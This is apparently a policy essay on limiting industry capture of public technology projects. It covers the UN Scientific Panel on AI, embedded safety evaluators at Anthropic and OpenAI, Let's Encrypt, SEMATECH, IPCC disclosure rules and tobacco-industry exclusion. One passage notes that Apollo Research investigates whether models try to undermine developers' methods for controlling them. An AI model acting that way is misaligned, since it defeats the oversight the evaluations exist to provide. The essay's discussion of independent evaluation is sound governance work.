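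Candidates for the UN panel must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so. A June 2025 draft from the UN (2025) only encouraged disclosure, so the rule became stricter during the negotiations. But the final resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it doesn't exclude company employees, although no more than two members can come from the same employer or country. The European Union (2025) says that experts on the AI Act's scientific panel should be independent of every AI provider.

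The UN's AI panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke, who negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments argued over the panel's independence from governments but widely agreed on protecting it from technology companies. They could not agree on detailed procedures, so the panel has to write its own.

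The UN Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the preliminary report included no declarations of members' interests. The report named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues added that none of this was evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

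Tucker and colleagues' most serious objection is that the panel relied heavily on developers' benchmark scores and on forecasts from people close to developers, even though it warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Replacing all four company employees on the panel with academics would not change this. The four hold a tenth of the seats and cannot outvote the other 36 members, but the companies decide what those members get to read about unreleased models.

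The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have excluded people with direct ties to industry or government from the panel's main committee. To draw on companies' expertise, it would have let them advise the committee through a separate council and allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group.

### Who lets the testers in

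Testing requires more cooperation from developers than a scientific review does, because the most useful tests happen before a model is released. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, and a year later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot order a company to hand over a model. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models for an evaluation, but the British and American institutes have relied mostly on voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer wrote about "the broken state of government evals".

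Meanwhile, companies have invited private evaluators inside. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information from them. OpenAI signed up four groups a month later.

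The first report on Anthropic shows how this works in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025.

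Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, and perhaps also a safety reason, but Anthropic alone decided which information it applied to. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

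Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A bank cannot choose or dismiss the government supervisors who work inside it, which weakens the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made between them and embedded evaluators.

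Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this standard better than Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude models and help sell them to businesses. Accenture may still do careful technical work, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

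OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine developers' methods for controlling them.

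OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

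A dispute over scope followed within three weeks. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may never see the evidence for an unwelcome finding, so OpenAI would have no such finding to redact. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

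### Whether a body can know enough without the companies

Supporters of including companies in international AI bodies argue that a body without them may know too little to be useful. METR's work at Anthropic supports this argument. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A panel of professors reading only Anthropic's public statements would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

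This is a better argument for giving institutions access to company information than for giving company employees seats. METR learned the figure because it could read internal documents, and it didn't need an Anthropic employee on its staff to do so. A company researcher on the UN panel serves in a personal capacity and presumably has a duty of confidentiality, so she can explain how training works in general but not what her employer's next model can do. Her expertise is valuable, but the panel could also get it by inviting her to give evidence.

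The reply is stronger for rule-making, because the experts who wrote the EU's code needed to know which tests a developer could carry out, and perhaps only the developers' engineers could tell them. The Commission could have got this information in workshops that other participants could watch, or at least read about in the minutes. Companies might have been less frank with an audience, but the drafters would have heard objections to what the companies told them.

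### Who would supply a "CERN for AI"

Several politicians and researchers have proposed a "CERN for AI", a laboratory where countries would pool money to build advanced models or study their safety. The UN panel thinks that building advanced AI is increasingly beyond individual states and will take "coalitions of countries or major stakeholders", according to Tech Policy Press. When the European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025, it compared them to a CERN for AI. However, CERN's member states own and govern the laboratory, whereas private partners are expected to pay most of a gigafactory's costs and the public gets computing time but no votes.

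Even with a council of governments in charge, the laboratory would have to buy its chips, probably from the same American companies that will supply the gigafactories. Nvidia owns its chip designs, so no buyer could give them to another manufacturer, as CERN could have done with its magnet design. A large joint order should at least get a better price.

An international AI laboratory would find it harder to recruit staff than CERN does. A particle physicist who wants to work with the most powerful collider has to go to CERN, because no company has one. But the most powerful AI computers belong to companies, which also pay their best researchers far more than an international organisation could. The laboratory might attract people who want to publish freely or work on safety, as the Apertus project did in Switzerland, but it would probably lose some of them to companies once it had trained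 them.

It would also need a model to start from. It could train one from scratch, as the Apertus team did, or save time by downloading an open-weight model. Renting a leading commercial model would be the riskiest choice. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. A laboratory that had built its research on either model would have had to stop work, even if its member states had voted to continue.

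How much this matters depends on the laboratory's purpose. To compete with the leading companies, it would need hundreds of thousands of chips and would have to buy them from firms that also supply, invest in or compete with those companies. A laboratory for safety research would need far fewer chips and could run many of its experiments on open models. But the models most in need of study are unreleased, so it would have to ask their developers for access, as METR and Apollo do. Its member governments could make that request harder to refuse, particularly if they included the United States.

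## Rules that limit capture, and what they cost

Founders have the most power over a consortium before any firm joins, because no firm can yet threaten to leave. That is the best time to decide what the project must achieve and who may change that goal.

### A purpose that members cannot rewrite

Suppose the founders of a cloud consortium require every certified service to let customers export their data in an open format, free of charge, within 30 days. They also require ministers to approve any change to this rule. Committees can still argue about the format, but a member that wants an exit fee has to ask ministers for it openly instead of getting a working group to soften the wording. This protects against the dilution that Bonfiglio says took place at Gaia-X.

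Gaia-X had a written mission, but it was too broad to offer protection. The software developer Bert Hubert argued in *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned* that the association was holding back better projects. The association replied that it had never set out to build a European cloud and was still following its 2021 mission to create "a federated open data infrastructure based on European values". Almost any outcome fits those words, so members could not use them to oppose a change.

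A firm that cannot change a consortium's purpose can still press for exceptions or a later start date. A minimum requirement therefore needs a start date that is hard to move. India's cap on payment apps had no such date and was repeatedly postponed. The drawback of a fixed purpose is that the founders may have chosen the wrong one.

### Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt gives away certificates, small files that let a browser check that it has reached the right website and encrypt the connection. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019), and at least 55% of page loads were still unencrypted.

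The founders of Let's Encrypt came from the browser maker Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan. According to a Let's Encrypt presentation, they wanted to encrypt close to 100% of the web within about five years. Anyone could check their progress against browser statistics. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) put the encrypted share of page loads at 39% when the service started and over 95% in many parts of the world ten years later. By then Let's Encrypt was serving 762 million websites. Browser makers had also helped by warning users about unencrypted pages, and the project does not claim all the credit.

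The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs the service, is a California public benefit corporation. In California this means a nonprofit, though some for-profit companies elsewhere use the same term. Aas and colleagues explain that the founders wanted an organisation with no owners and no profit motive so that it would serve the public over the long term. A sponsor cannot buy ISRG or collect a dividend from it. To influence it, a sponsor would have to persuade the board or threaten to stop funding it.

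ISRG's *About Internet Security Research Group* listed eight directors in August 2026. Amazon, the French cloud company OVHcloud, Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan had one director each. The other three were ISRG's executive director and two independents. The two directors from cloud companies would need three more votes to win a decision.

Corporate sponsors' threat to stop paying has also become weaker. They supplied 83% of ISRG's funding in 2018, as Aas and colleagues report, but sponsorships made up only 40% of its income in the first ten months of 2025. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, so if one sponsor had left, others could have made up the shortfall. A nonprofit like this would find it much harder to raise €4 billion for an AI data centre.

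Automation also protects the service from favouritism. Software checks each applicant and issues the certificate. Staff cannot override it, so they have no way to give a sponsor special treatment.

However, most of the sponsors were not incumbents in the market that Let's Encrypt changed. Certificate sellers such as Symantec and GoDaddy had the most to lose, while the early funders included Mozilla, Cisco and Akamai, which did not depend on selling certificates. Let's Encrypt is therefore good evidence for choosing funders whose interests fit the goal, but much weaker evidence that the same board could resist a sponsor whose main business was at stake.

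Browser makers don't need board seats to have power over ISRG, because a certificate is useless if browsers don't trust its issuer. In 2026 ISRG stopped issuing certificates that could also be used to identify users' software to a server, to comply with new rules for issuers that want browsers to trust them.

### SEMATECH

SEMATECH's members were incumbents. Fourteen American chipmakers founded it in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget.

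According to *DRAM Scam* (1992), a hostile article in the magazine Reason, SEMATECH was first meant to make and sell memory chips. The planners dropped that idea partly because the remaining American producers did not want a new competitor. IBM also feared it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The incumbents therefore helped limit the project before Congress had funded it. Their early influence does not count as capture under the four-part test, because there was not yet an agreed public purpose to move away from, but it may have mattered more than anything the members did later.

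Smaller firms complained about the cost of joining SEMATECH. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5% of them, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Executives at small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee, or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin, Texas. Members had lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, so the firms that could spare engineers did much of the work.

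Members also got new equipment first. SEMATECH initially barred equipment makers from selling non-members any machine it had helped develop for a period of one year, even though taxpayers had helped pay for these machines. It suspended the rule in late 1991 after fierce criticism. A government could have made equal access a condition of its funding from the start, but some firms might then have waited for the results instead of joining.

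Three members left SEMATECH in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original aim of developing better ways to make chips. It was giving much of its money to equipment manufacturers instead. In 1991 they received about $130 million of its $233 million budget, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

The new aim may well have been better than the old one. SEMATECH had planned to learn about manufacturing in a factory that sold nothing. Cypress's president, T.J. Rodgers, told Reason that this was "a preposterous charter", because chipmakers learn by producing in volume. Even Reason accepted that the work with equipment manufacturers was useful. If Congress had set every detail in 1987, SEMATECH might have had to keep the worse plan. Founders can reduce this risk by specifying the result they want and leaving the method open. Let's Encrypt, for example, kept its goal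 but dropped one method of checking who controls a website after a researcher found a flaw in that method.

### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. The first was that it committed firms to research they would otherwise have left to their rivals, since everyone would benefit from the results. Members' research spending should then have risen by up to about $100 million a year. The second was that it let firms share results and stop duplicating one another's work, which should have reduced their spending.

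They compared members with other American chip firms, allowing for each firm's age and earlier research spending and for conditions in each year. Membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year across the members. This fits the sharing explanation, in which firms get the same knowledge for less money. But firms that save money by sharing have good reason to share without a subsidy. The public paid $100 million a year into the consortium while its members cut their total research spending by about three times that amount.

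The estimate covers only six of the fourteen members and leaves out large firms such as IBM and AT&T. A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the effect small. The estimate also isn't evidence of capture, because saving money on duplicated work was a legitimate aim. The lesson for a public funder is to decide beforehand whether it wants more research or cheaper research, and to measure that.

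### Who may join and who may vote

SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies and turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988. The rule kept out a Japanese rival but did not help Cypress. Founders worried about a firm's size should set a limit based on size. CISPE set a €10 billion sales threshold, but it applied only to non-European providers.

CISPE allows one vote per corporate group, which stops a company from casting extra votes through its subsidiaries. This rule would not have stopped Microsoft from recruiting partners before Sweden voted on the company's document format.

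A cut-off date would help more. Only organisations that joined the consortium before a draft was published could vote on it. In Sweden, this would have left the decision to the original nine members, none of whom voted for the format. A company could still recruit partners years ahead, but it would have to keep them in the consortium without knowing which vote would matter.

The drawback is that some late arrivals have good reasons to come. A hospital may not hear of a standard until the draft threatens its records system. The consortium can let the hospital attend and comment without voting, which should also be easier to defend under European competition rules than a closed meeting. But none of these limits applies to the drafting work, which was the main subject of Scaleway's complaint about Gaia-X.

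### Declaring interests

Disclosure rules deal with the influence of individual experts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has had a conflict-of-interest policy since 2011. The current version, IPCC (2024), covers authors, review editors, elected leaders and the professional staff who support them. They fill in a form about their jobs, consulting work, research grants, investments, patents and who pays for their travel.

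The policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. An author who believes strongly in nuclear power has a bias, which the organisers can balance by also choosing an author who disagrees. If she owns shares in a reactor company that could profit from the report, she has a conflict of interest. She might resolve it by selling the shares or staying out of the relevant discussions.

The IPCC allows an author with a conflict of interest to continue if the author can make a "unique contribution" and the organisers can keep the conflict from harming the report. A committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for making the exception. This rule would suit an international AI body, which may occasionally need an engineer from a leading company. The UN does not have to publish conflicts of interest on its AI panel.

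There is little evidence of how well the IPCC's rules work. IPCC (2018) records that a committee reviewed the disclosure forms of all 45 elected leaders in 2013 and found no conflicts of interest. Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained too little information. The rules may have discouraged people with conflicts from standing for election, or the forms may not have revealed conflicts. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the forms are confidential and the IPCC destroys them five years after each round of reports.

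A company could also get round the rules. They cover only current interests, so someone who has just left an oil company may have nothing to declare. Fellow scientists decide most cases, and they may be reluctant to judge a colleague harshly. The rules do not cover the government delegates who approve the reports, so a company could try to influence a delegation instead, as shipping companies did at the International Maritime Organization. Still, disclosure is one of the least burdensome safeguards, because experts give up only some time and privacy.

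### Paying for missing delegates

Small firms and consumers seldom find it worth attending standards committees themselves, so the EU pays some organisations to attend on their behalf. ANEC represents consumers, and other groups represent workers, small businesses and the environment. Regulation 1025/2012 allows this funding and requires the European standards bodies to help such groups take part.

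ANEC sends experts to technical committees, where they can comment on drafts and propose changes. A consumer expert might notice that a safety standard for a kettle doesn't account for children touching it. But national standards bodies cast the formal votes, so ANEC has to persuade them.

The funding has not produced equal representation, and civil society has only a small presence on the EU's AI standards committee. That presence would probably have been even smaller without the money, but nobody has tested this by comparing similar committees with and without funded delegates.

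Matching a large company's effort would take much more money. Scaleway spent perhaps €500,000 a year on Gaia-X and still could not keep up. That is only 0.05% of the €1 billion the EU has committed to AI gigafactories. Companies can respond by sending more people and more proposals, so a consortium may also need to limit how many proposals each member submits at a time.

Public funding also creates dependence. A group that relies on the European Commission for most of its budget may hesitate to criticise it. Multi-year grants would reduce this risk.

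### Writing rules and running services separately

Bonfiglio told the AI Now Institute that if he could restart Gaia-X, he would create two legal entities. A think tank would write the standards, with a delivery plan for each working group. A company would sell services, funded at first by part of the members' fees and later by public and private investors.

An organisation that both writes the rules and runs a service has a reason to write rules that suit that service. It may also be slow to enforce a rule that would disrupt the service. India's payments corporation, for example, has to limit the largest apps and also keep payments running smoothly.

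Let's Encrypt is a good example of separation, because ISRG runs the service but does not own the rules that the service follows. The founders of Let's Encrypt wrote the first version of ACME, the steps by which a website's software proves that it controls its address and receives a certificate. They then took ACME to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone can join. According to Aas and colleagues, outside researchers found subtle weaknesses in how ACME confirmed identities, and other reviewers suggested privacy improvements. The final standard fixed these problems, and any other certificate issuer can use it.

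The task force also benefited from starting with a system that already worked. Hubert similarly recommends that future European cloud projects run on their own services as soon as possible. People who never have to use the rules they write can easily produce rules that nobody needs. Hubert complains that Gaia-X's documents did not define basic cloud services and that its large corporate members hadn't involved people who had built such services.

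A company that cannot control the standards body might invest in the operating company or become its largest supplier. Bonfiglio's plan would need a limit on any one investor's shares and a ban on holding senior posts in both organisations. It would also require two boards and two sets of managers, which a small project may not be able to afford.

### A second supplier and a tested exit

The best defence against a powerful supplier is being able to leave. A public project should have a second supplier, keep its data in open formats and regularly move a real service from one supplier to the other. France's Health Data Hub would have learned much sooner which parts of its system were hard to move if it had tested this every year.

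The EU's Data Act removes one obstacle to changing cloud providers by banning switching charges from 12 January 2027, including fees for moving data out. Those charges may be a small part of the total cost of switching. Suppose a hospital has 500 terabytes of data and its provider charges €0.05 a gigabyte to move it. The fee would be €25,000. If two developers then spent a year rebuilding the hospital's software for the new cloud, at €100,000 each, their work would cost €200,000, eight times the fee, and the ban would not reduce that cost.

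Providers have other ways to keep customers. The Act does not count early termination penalties as switching charges, and it still lets providers recover the cost of moving data between two clouds that a customer uses at once. A software company can charge more for running its programs on a rival's cloud, as CISPE accused Microsoft of doing. A public buyer can prevent some of this with a contract that limits the penalties and secures the right to use the software elsewhere.

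Using two suppliers costs more than using one, because staff have to learn both systems and may have to avoid the best features of each. At Azure's average price since 2019, a second cloud would cost the Health Data Hub about €1.6 million a year. That may be too much for an archive that could close for a month without serious harm, but it seems reasonable for a service that hospitals need every day.

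### Keeping an industry out

The strictest safeguard is to exclude the industry concerned. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should deal with the industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it, according to *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons*.

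Most governments have done little of what the guidelines recommend. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, checked 155 countries against 24 recommendations and found that they had implemented only 16%. Most of what they had implemented came from general rules, such as those on political donations, that governments had adopted for other reasons. New measures usually covered only the health ministry, so a tobacco company could offer to help the finance ministry fight smuggling, or send a third party to speak for it.

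The effect of exclusion is harder to judge where governments do apply it. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that Britain has some of the most advanced tobacco policies and is also among the countries that have done most to implement Article 5.3. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compared 30 countries and found weaker tobacco policies where the industry interfered more. But a government determined to reduce smoking will probably both exclude the industry and pass strict laws, so these patterns do not show that exclusion caused the laws.

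For *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 Indian states that had adopted such policies. Participants thought the policies had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies refuse the industry's money. However, a company that stops sponsoring school events may still lobby in private. Fewer than half of the states had an active committee to oversee the policy, and many officials outside the health departments had never heard of it.

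Excluding tobacco companies makes sense because the public goal is to reduce sales of their product. A hyperscaler's conflict of interest is narrower. Amazon may lose money if customers can leave easily, but it benefits as much as anyone from better security. A public cloud project could therefore exclude Amazon from decisions about switching providers and still use its engineers' advice on security.

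Broad exclusion can also shut out useful people. Philip Morris, quoted by WHO (2025), objects that officials misread Article 5.3 and keep out groups unconnected with the industry. The company has an interest in saying so, but the risk would be serious in AI, where many independent researchers have received grants, computing credits or salaries from the large companies. A better rule for most AI projects would allow companies to give evidence and require officials to publish a record of every meeting.

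### The case against strict rules

Each safeguard discourages some people from taking part, and the most skilled people often have the most alternatives. An AI engineer who would have to sell shares and disclose past clients may decide not to join an expert panel. Fixed requirements, such as paperwork and minimum fees, are hardest on small organisations. If a consortium adopts too many rules to limit large firms' influence, those firms could be the only ones with the resources to comply.

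Rules against foreign incumbents can also protect weak domestic firms. SEMATECH's later goal was to keep at least one American-owned supplier in each important area of chipmaking equipment. Reason argued that chipmakers were already spending billions of dollars a year on equipment and materials, and could support American suppliers themselves if they thought it worthwhile. It also described how a 1986 trade agreement meant to protect American chipmakers led to a shortage of memory chips, with windfall profits for Japanese producers and higher prices for American computer makers. Reason opposed industrial policy in general, but its warning is still useful for governments that require the use of domestic AI models.

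Trade law also limits how far governments can exclude foreign suppliers. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement requires its members, which include the EU and the United States, to treat one another's suppliers no worse than their own in the contracts it covers. The agreement has security exceptions, but a government that invokes them for every piece of office software will have trouble defending itself. Requirements that any company could in principle meet, such as open formats and a tested way to switch suppliers, are usually legally safer than a ban based on nationality, and they would also apply to a domestic incumbent.

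This objection is strong against exclusion and nationality rules but much weaker against a clear purpose, a voting cut-off, published interests or a yearly exit test, which place little burden on honest members. Governments should probably start with those and exclude firms only from decisions where they have a direct conflict of interest.

A public AI project's priorities depend on what it needs most from companies. A computing site needs protection from its largest customer and its chipmaker. A national model has to survive the loss of its developer. An international body mostly needs evidence it can check. The table applies each safeguard to these cases.

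| Safeguard | Public compute | National AI models | International AI bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed purpose and minimum requirements | Guarantee public users a share of capacity, including large blocks | Set the languages, tasks and degree of openness before choosing a developer | Define the questions to answer and publish any change |
| Limits on membership and votes | Limit how much capacity one corporate group can rent | Keep contestants from deciding how judges score them | Give each state one vote and companies none |
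| Disclosure of interests | Publish chipmakers' investments in bidders | Publish evaluators' ties to developers | Publish experts' employers, shares and grants |
| Funded delegates | Pay university and small-firm users to help oversee the site | Pay speakers of smaller languages to test the model | Pay for researchers from poorer countries |
| Separate rules and services | Let an independent panel allocate public computing time | Keep the evaluator separate from the developer | Keep model testing separate from any laboratory that builds models |
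| Second supplier and tested exit | Run some work on another maker's chips every year | Hold a copy of the weights and test it on another host | Keep open models available and buy from several suppliers |
| Exclusion | Keep suppliers out of purchasing decisions | Keep vendors out of decisions on renewing their contracts | Keep company staff from judging their employers' models |
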